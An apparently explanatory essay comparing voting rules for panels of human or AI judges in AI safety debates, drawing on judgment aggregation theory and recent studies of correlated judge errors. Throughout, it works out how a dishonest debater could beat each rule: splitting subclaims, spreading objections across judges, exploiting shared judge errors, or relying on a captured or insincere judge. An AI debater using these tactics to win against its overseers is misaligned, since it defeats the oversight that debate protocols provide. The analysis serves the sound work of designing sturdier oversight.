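Two more cases contain signs of strategy among judges. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), taxpayers lost 5–4 because two justices wanted to overrule a precedent that neither party had asked the Court to overrule. Both thought the precedent covered the case, so Cohen thinks they might otherwise have had to side with the taxpayers. Friedman and Weymark report Post and Salop's analysis of a 1989 case in which Justice Scalia did not give his view on a second issue. His likely view would have revealed a split, and if he had given it while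 the justices were still discussing the case, others might have changed their votes. The opinions don't show whether any of this was deliberate.

### Where the comparison with AI debate fails

Mongin explains that legal doctrine fixes both the issues in a court case and how the answers decide it. Advocates therefore cannot write their own issues the way a proponent in a debate often can. This makes court an easier test of issue voting than debate, so its record in court is little evidence of how well it resists a debater who designs the subclaims to split the panel.

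The main arguments for issue voting also depend on precedent. Lower courts need to know what the law is, so a judgment that contradicts its own reasoning does damage far beyond the case. A verdict on whether to merge one piece of code sets no precedent. Verdicts used in training do affect later debates, but training rewards whatever won, whether or not the panel's reasons were coherent.

Appeal judges discuss cases and publish their reasons. Kennedy and Ambro knew how their colleagues had voted, so they could defer to them, and Ambro's opinion let outsiders see what he had done and criticise it. AI judges that vote separately and return only a yes or no cannot defer to one another in this way.

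## What do tests of panels judging AI outputs and debates show?

No published experiment seems to compare the two voting rules in AI debate, and most debate experiments use single judges. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that reading debates raised people's accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 from 63% to 70%, but each person judged alone. Other researchers have counted the votes of small groups after a debate, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes, and had panels of AI models vote on the separate parts of an answer.

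### Panels that vote after a debate

The nearest thing to a test is Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In a pair about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each arguing for one statement in three short turns.

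Across five experiments, 507 people served as judges. They chose a statement before and after the debate (or, in one experiment, after hearing a single AI adviser) and said how confident they were.

Carro and colleagues formed their human voting panels after the debates, by sorting people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The members never met as panels. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the count gave more weight to confident judges, these figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant, but after the debate the two ways of counting differed by only two groups out of 72.

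Much of the gain came from the debates themselves. About 20% of the people in these groups switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 7% switched the other way, a net gain of 13 points. Voting increased the gain to 19 points for the groups.

Accuracy also depended on what the group's members believed at the start. In half the groups, a majority began with the correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and these groups were right 83% of the time after the debate. The other groups were right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it.

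The AI panels did worse. Carro and colleagues built the panels from three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to start from a correct or an incorrect general belief. With three judges, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under confidence-weighted voting. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven didn't gain significantly either. Making three judges discuss the debate until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

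These figures are limited evidence about ordinary AI panels because of how the panels were built. Half had a majority with the correct belief and half had a majority with the incorrect one, and the debates mostly pushed judges further towards the belief they started with, so an accuracy near 50% is to be expected. Without those instructions, single judges were usually about 85% accurate or better before the debate, and the effect of debate varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not significant. Carro and colleagues did not test voting on panels that mix different models.

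Each panel voted on a single statement, which is the main limitation for choosing between voting rules. No verdict had to be derived from votes on other statements, so the premise-based and conclusion-based rules would have given the same verdict every time.

In a smaller result that bears on the choice, people's answers about the specific statements matched their general beliefs only 67% of the time before the debate. Not every mismatch is a contradiction, because someone can know that Concorde flew and still be wrong about American policy. But someone who believes both that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft and that a ban held back the existing market for supersonic flights is contradicting themselves. Judgment aggregation theory assumes that no judge does this, but a debate panel could easily include judges who do. Their votes on the root claim would then differ from the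 verdicts implied by their votes on the subclaims.

### AI judges tend to make the same mistakes

The case for a bigger panel depends on judges making independent errors, which AI judges don't do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language questions. In two sets, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

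On the first set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they are always wrong on the same questions. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, a panel of three is worth about 1.7 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the total above 2.6.

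| Questions | Nine-model panel | Best single model | Expected if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% | 2.2 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% | 2.4 |
| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% | 2.5 |

On the first set, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question on average. The more sophisticated ways of combining votes that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors, even when they used the correct answers.

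The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to panels, since someone setting up a debate may not know in advance which judge is best. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. In a debate about whether a function returns the right value, the judges' errors might be less correlated, or more correlated if the debaters find a mistake that all the models tend to make.

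Copies of one model make even more similar errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking the same model several times. On one test, the error correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors and by 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

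A similar pattern appears when judges grade work against a list of criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models' grades was less accurate than the best single judge on every set of tasks, by up to 14.7 points. The researchers also examined 83 cases in which a judge called Jev was confidently wrong, and the median gave the same wrong answer in all of them.

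Correlated errors make split profiles rarer. Suppose three judges vote on two true subclaims and each judge is right about each subclaim 70% of the time. With probability *c*, all three judges give the same answer on a subclaim, and otherwise their errors are independent. This makes the correlation between two judges' errors *c*. A split needs a two-to-one vote on both subclaims, so its probability is (1 − *c*)² times the 13.0% calculated earlier for independent judges.

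| Error correlation | Majority is right about a subclaim | Chance of a split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 13.0% |
| 0.39, as among Kohli's nine models | 75.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.70, as in some MiniMax juries | 72.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.95, as in some Qwen3 juries | 70.4% | 0.03% |

A debater who fools one copy of a model will usually fool them all, so a panel of three copies is hardly better than one judge. Only for that reason may the choice of voting rule hardly matter on such a panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) argues that adding independent, competent advisers makes the majority more reliable but disagreement more frequent. The voting rule therefore matters most on panels of independent, competent judges, which also protect best against a misleading debater.

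Shared errors are a particular worry in debate because debaters can look for them. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues set out to test this argument. People also have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. In a study with 369 participants, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side argued moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong.

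### Both ways of counting are already in use

Outside debate, AI panels already vote on the parts of an answer. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke the correct answer to each question into short assertions, about 45 per question in the harder part of the test. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether the system's answer contained each assertion.

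This is only the first half of the premise-based rule, because the benchmark reports the share of assertions that pass and doesn't use a connection rule to decide whether the whole answer is acceptable. The judges also had an easier job than debate judges. They compared an answer with an assertion that experts had already checked, so they didn't have to work out whether the assertion was true. Even so, any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the assertions.

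*DLawBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on legal consultations, combines the votes at a later stage. Three AI judges each decide whether a system's work meets each requirement on a list. Each judge's decisions produce a score, and the panel's score is the median of the three. This resembles a conclusion-based vote in which organisers work out each judge's overall verdict from that judge's answers on the parts.

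The two methods can give different scores from the same ballots, which is a form of the discursive dilemma. Suppose an answer must meet three requirements, and each of three judges thinks it fails a different one. Each judge gives it two out of three, so the median is 67%. But every requirement passes by two votes to one, so voting on the requirements separately gives 100%.

The DLawBench researchers explain their choice of the median by comparing it with the average, which would have moved more than half the scores in two categories by more than 0.05. A median limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky proved that a single corrupted judge can bias standard polling without limit. Researchers who have kept the individual ballots from such benchmarks could count them both ways to see how often the results differ. This would take little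 work, but it would not show how debaters respond to each rule.

### When the majority outvotes a warning

A majority vote can overrule the one correct objection on a panel. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave three AI judges 150 factual claims that an existing dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The panel wrongly took a side on 28 claims.

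Xu had complete votes for 27 of these mistakes. In 14 of them, all three judges took the same side. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side. So in almost half of the 27, one judge had seen a reason not to reach the verdict.

Xu also tried letting a single judge's "conflicting" vote stop the panel from taking a side. The error rate on claims with conflicting evidence fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 67% because some of the lone objections were mistaken.

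*Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses panels of models to check written reasoning, found a similar trade-off when it compared three ways of combining the jurors' findings. Majority voting had the highest precision, so the findings it kept were the most likely to be correct. But its recall was only 38% to 63%, so it missed a large share of what the jurors should have found.

The code panel had two lone objections like these, one to each subclaim, and only the conclusion-based rule counted them. Xu's results suggest that such objections are right often enough to matter, but also show why a panel that counted all of them would reject more true claims.

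Xu's study also tested a fixed rule for turning findings about subclaims into a verdict, which few studies have done. One model broke each factual claim into subclaims and assessed the evidence for each, and the rule then produced the verdict. On claims with one-sided evidence, this method was 39% accurate, compared with 78% when the panel judged the claims directly. Xu attributes the drop to the fact that the rule cannot identify which subclaims matter most.

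This result is only weak evidence against premise-based voting, because a single model assessed the subclaims, its breakdowns were sometimes poor, and nobody challenged those breakdowns in a debate. In the code example, everyone agrees in advance that both subclaims are necessary, so nobody needs to weigh them. The result is a stronger reason for caution about debates whose subclaims are only loosely connected to the root claim.

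Xu also asked newer models, separately from the overall verdict, whether the evidence contained both support for a claim and a case against it. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. In these cases, the models' overall verdicts contradicted their own answers about the evidence. The result of a conclusion-based count may therefore depend heavily on whether the judges vote on the root claim directly or the organisers work out each judge's verdict from its votes on the subclaims.

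### The missing experiment

An experiment comparing the two voting rules would use the same debates and judges for both. It would need questions for which the researchers know the right answer to the root claim and every subclaim. Code would suit this well, because they could plant a known bug or security hole in some samples and leave others sound. They would fix in advance the rule connecting the subclaims to the root claim, and include some root claims that need every subclaim to be true and some that need only one.

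After each debate, every judge would vote on all the subclaims and on the root claim, without seeing the other judges' votes. Half the judges should vote on the root claim first, because thinking about the subclaims might change their overall view. The ballots then give three verdicts to score against the known answers:

- the premise-based verdict;
- the majority of the judges' direct votes on the root claim;
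- the majority of the root verdicts that follow from each judge's own subclaim votes.

The researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, since the voting rules tend to produce different errors. They should also publish every ballot so that others can replace one judge's votes with whatever votes a debater needs and count how often the verdict changes. This would test the earlier calculations about captured judges on real votes.

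Such an experiment has to be large because the premise-based verdict and the verdict from the judges' own subclaim votes differ only on split profiles. If the premise-based rule is right on 70% of these, researchers need about 50 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the rule does better than a coin toss. With two true subclaims and judges who are right 70% of the time, getting 50 split profiles takes about 400 debates if the judges' errors are independent, about 1,000 at the correlation Kohli measured, and more than 4,000 at a correlation of 0.70. If the 72 human groups in Carro and colleagues' study had voted on two subclaims, they would have produced about nine splits at best. Splits would be more frequent with three or four subclaims, and with judges from different model families or professions.

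Scoring the same debates under both rules shows which rule handles the same arguments better, but not which is harder to exploit, because debaters who know the rule may argue differently. Carro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work. Their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results describe average performance, not the worst a determined debater could do.

A second stage would therefore randomly assign each question to one of the rules, and either tell the debaters which rule applies or train them to win under it. This would show whether debaters learn the tactics that each rule favours in theory. The proponent should write the subclaims in some of these debates and the researchers should write them in others. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether the proponent gained from the voting rule or from choosing what the panel votes on.

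## Would another voting procedure resist debaters better?

Other rules besides the premise-based and conclusion-based ones can turn the code panel's votes into a verdict. The impossibility theorems show that every alternative gives something up, so this section compares what each one gives up and what a debater can still do under it. Throughout, the organisers fix the connection rule in advance, and the root claim requires every subclaim unless the text says otherwise.

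### Supermajorities

The organisers could accept a claim, or its negation, only if a large majority of judges supports it. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, work out how large that majority has to be. Let *z* be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set of claims on the agenda. If *n* judges vote and every claim needs *m* votes, the panel can never contradict itself exactly when

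*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*

The proof relies on counting rejections. A consistent judge rejects at least one of the *z* claims, so the panel casts at least *n* rejections. If all *z* claims passed, each would have at most *n* − *m* rejections, for a total of at most *z*(*n* − *m*). By the inequality, that total is less than *n*, so at least one claim must fail.

With *k* subclaims, the largest such set contains all the subclaims and the denial of the root claim, so *z* is *k* + 1. The code panel would need more than two votes out of three, so it would have to be unanimous, and it would then decide nothing. A panel of nine could meet its threshold without being unanimous.

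| Subclaims | *z* | Votes needed out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |

Pettit once suggested deferring to a group's opinion only when a supermajority holds it, and gave 70% as an example. List (2006) points out in *When to defer to supermajority testimony* that 70% is enough to prevent contradictions among three connected claims but not among four. If four people each reject a different one of four claims that cannot all be true, every claim has 75% support. List adds that a threshold too low to prevent all contradictions still rules out the most blatant ones. With seven votes out of nine, for example, any contradiction must involve at least five claims. This helps little in a debate, because the verdict on the root claim decides the winner however many subclaims the contradiction involves.

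A high threshold leaves more questions undecided. Suppose nine judges each have a 70% chance of being right about each of two subclaims, their errors are independent, and every verdict needs seven votes. The panel accepts the root claim if both subclaims pass.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims true | 21% | 10% | 69% |
| One true, one false | 0.2% | 71% | 29% |

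An ordinary premise-based vote would accept 81% of the true root claims and 9% of the false ones.

The organisers also have to decide who wins an undecided debate. If the critic wins, three judges who doubt the same subclaim are enough to defeat the root claim. If the debate counts as a draw, a debater who is losing can try for a draw instead. To get one, a critic facing nine convinced judges again needs three of them to doubt the same subclaim, and a proponent facing nine hostile judges needs three of them to accept every subclaim.

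Thresholds can also differ between claims. For two subclaims, A and B, Dietrich and List's result requires the thresholds for accepting A, accepting B and denying the root claim to add up to more than 2*n*. A panel of nine judges could therefore require seven votes to accept a subclaim but only five to accept or reject the root claim, since 7 + 7 + 5 is 19, which is more than 18. Every debate would then have a winner, and the findings on the subclaims would never contradict the verdict. But the vote on the root claim would still decide the debate, as it does under the conclusion-based rule, so a critic could still win by giving different judges different objections.

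*Local Supermajorities* (Cariani 2015) explores thresholds that depend partly on the votes cast. With such thresholds, a panel might not need one designed for the worst case. But if the threshold for one claim depends on votes about other claims, a judge can sometimes manipulate the verdict on that claim by voting differently on the others.

### The nearest consistent verdicts

Another approach, the Kemeny rule, picks the consistent set of verdicts that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Endriss and colleagues call this a distance-based procedure. The numbers of contradicted votes for the code panel are as follows.

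| Verdicts on A, B and the root claim | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets tie, and each is one judge's ballot. The organisers need a further rule to break such ties, and on this panel that rule determines who wins.

On larger panels, the procedure usually gives a clear answer. When majorities accept every subclaim but reject the root claim, it overturns the narrowest of those majorities. Suppose three of seven judges accept both subclaims, two accept only A and two accept only B. Each subclaim passes five to two and the root claim fails four to three, so the procedure accepts the root claim. If instead one judge accepts both, three accept only A and three accept only B, each subclaim passes four to three and the root claim fails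 six to one, so the procedure rejects the root claim and one of the subclaims. With two subclaims, this is the compromise rule that Alabert and Farré tested, except when there is a tie.

The distance-based procedure never accepts a root claim that every judge rejects, because at least one subclaim must then have a narrower majority than the unanimous one against the root claim. This can also be a disadvantage. If nine judges each reject a different one of nine subclaims, the procedure rejects the root claim, even though it is about 98% likely to be true by the earlier calculation for honest judges.

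It also doesn't stop a proponent who splits up a subclaim. When the five judges in the earlier example vote separately on login, uploads and payments, each subclaim passes by four to one, while the root claim fails by only three to two. The procedure therefore overturns the vote on the root claim, and the code is merged.

A critic can also still benefit from an insincere judge. If judge 3 on the code panel votes no on B, B fails by two to one. The majorities are then consistent, and the root claim loses without a tie-break.

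Distance-based verdicts are generally hard to compute. Endriss and colleagues show that finding one can require solving a series of NP-complete problems, and de Haan shows that, on standard assumptions, working out which issues an outsider should add or remove is even harder. But a debate with a short list of subclaims is again an easy case, because it requires comparing only a few majorities.

The method of Camps and colleagues avoids an arbitrary tie-break. It gives each claim at least as much support as the weakest of the claims that together imply it. On the code panel, A and B have two-thirds support each, so the root claim gets two-thirds as well. But two-thirds of the judges reject the root claim, so it is tied. A and B also end up tied, and the method leaves all three questions undecided.

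Some distance-based rules also aim to treat the judges fairly. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) describes one that minimizes the number of verdicts the most dissatisfied judge disagrees with. In a debate, this would help a captured judge. Suppose eight of nine judges accept A, B and the root claim, and a captured judge rejects all three. If the panel sides with the eight, the captured judge disagrees with three verdicts. If it accepts one subclaim and rejects the other along with the root claim, nobody disagrees with more than two, so the rule chooses this result and the critic wins. This kind of fairness makes sense when people have to live with the outcome, as when a kindergarten teacher chooses toys for the children, but debate judges have no such stake. Botan and colleagues also prove that rules of this kind are always open to insincere voting.

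### Voting in sequence

Many groups vote on one question at a time and treat their earlier answers as settled. The code panel would do the same if it voted on a claim only when its earlier verdicts left that claim open. List (2002), *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls a decision path-dependent if the order of the questions can change the result.

| Order | Decided by vote | Follows without a vote | Winner |
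|---|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims, then the root claim | A yes, B yes | Root claim yes | Proponent |
| A and the root claim, in either order, then B | A yes, root claim no | B no | Critic |
| B and the root claim, in either order, then A | B yes, root claim no | A no | Critic |

In the second row, the panel concludes that the code has a security hole, although two of the three judges think it is secure. In an example from Dietrich and List, a government of three decides to take action against a country, and agrees that action is right if and only if the country has weapons of mass destruction. The government then has to conclude that the country has these weapons, although two of its members believe it doesn't.

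Sequential majority voting provably gives the same result in every order only if the agenda has no minimally inconsistent set of more than two claims. A debate fails this condition when two subclaims together imply the root claim, because the two subclaims and the denial of the root claim form a set of three. With an odd number of judges, the same condition determines whether judges can gain by voting insincerely. Fixing the order in advance stops the debaters from choosing it, but judges can still gain by voting insincerely.

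If the order is fixed and the subclaims come first, sequential voting is the same as the premise-based rule. If the root claim comes first, it gives the conclusion-based verdict but attributes the root claim's failure to whichever subclaim comes last. So sequential voting offers the organisers nothing new, and it lets any debater who can influence the order win the debate.

List points out that the order in which claims are considered can matter even for one person. Two valid arguments can each start from premises that a person is inclined to accept and still reach opposite conclusions. A judge who finds each of twenty subclaims plausible but doubts the root claim is in this position. The proponent would like the judge to commit to the subclaims before learning what they imply, while the critic would rather the judge start with the root claim. The organisers can limit both tactics by showing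 the judges the root claim and all the subclaims before anyone votes.

### Bringing the judges into line

Majority voting is also safe if the judges can line up so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. List calls this condition unidimensional alignment. With two subclaims, A and B, it fails exactly when the panel includes a judge who accepts both, a judge who accepts only A and a judge who accepts only B, as the code panel does. A single unusual judge can break the alignment of a large panel, but the majorities may still be consistent without it.

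Dietrich and List mention a hypothesis from democratic theory that discussion can lead a group to see a question along one dimension. The judges on the code panel might agree, for example, that the code works and that only its security is in doubt. The two voting rules would then give the same result.

On the code panel, alignment results if any one judge changes their mind about one subclaim. The judges have cast four yes votes and two no votes on the subclaims. If one yes becomes a no, the root claim loses under both rules, and if one no becomes a yes, it wins under both. Discussion therefore removes the contradiction, but the winner depends on which vote changes, and a debater needs to influence only one judge.

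Discussion also gives a captured judge a chance to persuade colleagues. Under the premise-based rule, a critic can use it to focus the judges' scattered doubts on one fault. Discussion can also make judges less accurate, as it did for the AI panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The organisers would still need a voting rule for panels whose opinions don't line up after discussion.

### Drawing one judge by lot

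The organisers could let every judge vote on everything, draw one judge at random, and adopt that judge's whole ballot. The verdicts would always be consistent because they would all come from one consistent judge. The code panel would accept the root claim one time in three.

This procedure chooses one judge by lot to be a dictator. The panel adopts exactly the verdicts on that judge's ballot, and the other ballots have no effect. Dietrich and List show that dictatorships are immune to manipulation, and this immunity carries over to the lottery, so no judge who wants the panel to share their opinions can gain by lying.

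Letting a randomly chosen judge decide reduces accuracy, because the panel is then no better than its average member. With two subclaims and judges who are each right about each subclaim 70% of the time, a random judge reaches the right root verdict 74.5% of the time on average, however large the panel. Eleven judges using the premise-based rule reach it 92.5% of the time.

Under the lottery, one captured judge among eleven decides 9% of the debates, which is the chance of being drawn. In the earlier calculation, a captured judge decided 19% of debates under the premise-based rule and 25% under the conclusion-based rule when the root claim was true, and 10% and 3% when one subclaim was false. The lottery is therefore the safest of the three against a captured judge who attacks a true claim, but the conclusion-based rule is the safest against one who defends a false claim.

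Under a lottery, the honest judges can never outvote the others. A proponent who fools one judge in three wins a third of the time, whereas a majority vote on the root claim would reject the claim every time. Over many training debates, the proponent's average reward would match the share of judges who accept the root claim, so lying would earn a little reward even if it fooled only a minority of judges. The critic could also win over each judge with a different objection, as under the conclusion-based rule. The organisers must draw the judge after the debate, or the debaters will tailor their arguments to that judge.

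### Taking both votes and returning split cases

The organisers could also apply both rules to the same ballots, accept the verdict when they agree, and send the case back for more debate when they don't. Because the conclusion-based rule accepts only root claims that the premise-based rule also accepts, this has three consequences:

- the panel accepts exactly the root claims that the conclusion-based rule accepts;
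- it rejects exactly the root claims that the premise-based rule rejects;
- it returns every other case, including the code panel's.

When one true subclaim is enough to establish the final claim, the two voting rules exchange roles. When the final claim depends on the subclaims in a more complicated way, passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other, but the panel can still return every case where the two tests give different results.

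For eleven judges who are right about each of two subclaims 70% of the time, the figures given earlier imply these results.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both subclaims true | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| One true, one false | 1.5% | 93% | 6% |

The first round therefore has as few false acceptances as the conclusion-based rule and as few false rejections as the premise-based rule. If the organisers send returned cases to new panels, whose errors are independent, until one reaches a verdict, they accept 76% of true root claims and 1.6% of false ones. A true claim takes 1.6 panels on average, or about 18 judges. Some of the improvement comes from using more judges. A single premise-based panel of 17 would accept 92% of the true claims and 3.9% of the false ones.

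The ballots also show which objections the next round should address. On the code panel, judge 2 doubts that the code is secure and judge 3 doubts that it works, so the proponent has to answer both objections and the critic has to persuade other judges to share at least one of them.

A losing debater may aim for a return instead of a win. Suppose all three judges accept both subclaims and the critic can change two votes. The critic wins outright with six of the 15 possible pairs and forces a return with another six, while the other three leave the result unchanged. If all three judges reject both subclaims and the proponent can change four votes, the proponent wins outright with three of the 15 possible sets and forces a return with six, while the other six leave the result unchanged. Forcing a return takes each debater only as much persuasion as winning under the rule that favours them.

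A critic who keeps forcing returns effectively wins if nobody merges the code while the debate continues. The organisers can limit the number of rounds, but they then need a rule for the last round, and the debater it favours can try to keep the panel split until then. Judges can also still change the outcome by voting insincerely. On the code panel, judge 3 can turn a return into a rejection by voting no on B.

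Long arguments might never produce a verdict. Judges who are 95% sure of each of twenty independent subclaims, and who vote directly on the root claim, would split the same way each time the case came back to them. More debate helps only if it makes them more confident in the subclaims or reduces how many there are.

### Probabilities instead of votes

Yes-or-no votes don't show how sure the judges are, so the organisers might ask for probabilities and average them. But the result then depends on whether they average before or after combining the subclaims. Suppose two judges consider two independent subclaims, A and B. One gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. Each judge therefore gives the root claim 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the average is also 0.09. If the organisers average the subclaims first, they get 0.5 for each, and the root claim gets 0.5 × 0.5 =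 0.25.

The averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09 could all be right if A and B were seldom true together, but both judges consider them independent. Whether 0.09 or 0.25 is the better answer depends on where the judges' opinions come from. If each judge has separate evidence and each subclaim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the opposing opinions cancel out and 0.25 is correct.

Taking the median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, makes the conflict worse. In the next table, each yes on the code panel becomes 0.9 and each no becomes 0.1.

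| | A | B | Root claim | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Judge 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Judge 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

If the panel averages the judges' probabilities, the root claim stays below one half whether the panel aggregates on the subclaims or on the final claim. Using medians brings back the original dilemma, because the root claim then comes out very likely or very unlikely depending on which of the two the panel aggregates.

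In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List find the same problem with economic forecasts. Three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which must equal the product of the first two. Each expert's estimates are consistent, but the average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The medians are also inconsistent.

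They still prefer the median overall, partly because it resists exaggeration. Suppose three judges each give a claim a probability of 0.6. If a critic gets one of them to report 0, the average falls to 0.4 and the claim fails, but the median stays at 0.6. The medians on different questions are also consistent with each other when, for any two judges, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. But the code panel doesn't meet this condition, because judge 2 is more confident than judge 3 about A and less confident about B.

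For other cases, Dietrich and List suggest taking the median on each premise and calculating everything else from those medians. This is the premise-based rule applied to numbers, and it gives the code panel's root claim 0.81. Insincere judges and proponents who choose the subclaims can manipulate it in the same way.

Probabilities also give the critic a new tactic when the argument is long. If judges are 99% sure of each of twenty independent subclaims, the root claim is 82% likely. A critic who lowers the judges' confidence in each subclaim to 95% cuts that to 36%, even though the judges still believe every subclaim and would pass each one in a yes-or-no vote.

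Dietrich and List also extend Condorcet's jury theorem to medians. If judges only tend to be competent, larger panels are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below certainty because some situations mislead most of the judges at once. A persuasive false argument that the whole panel hears can create such a situation.
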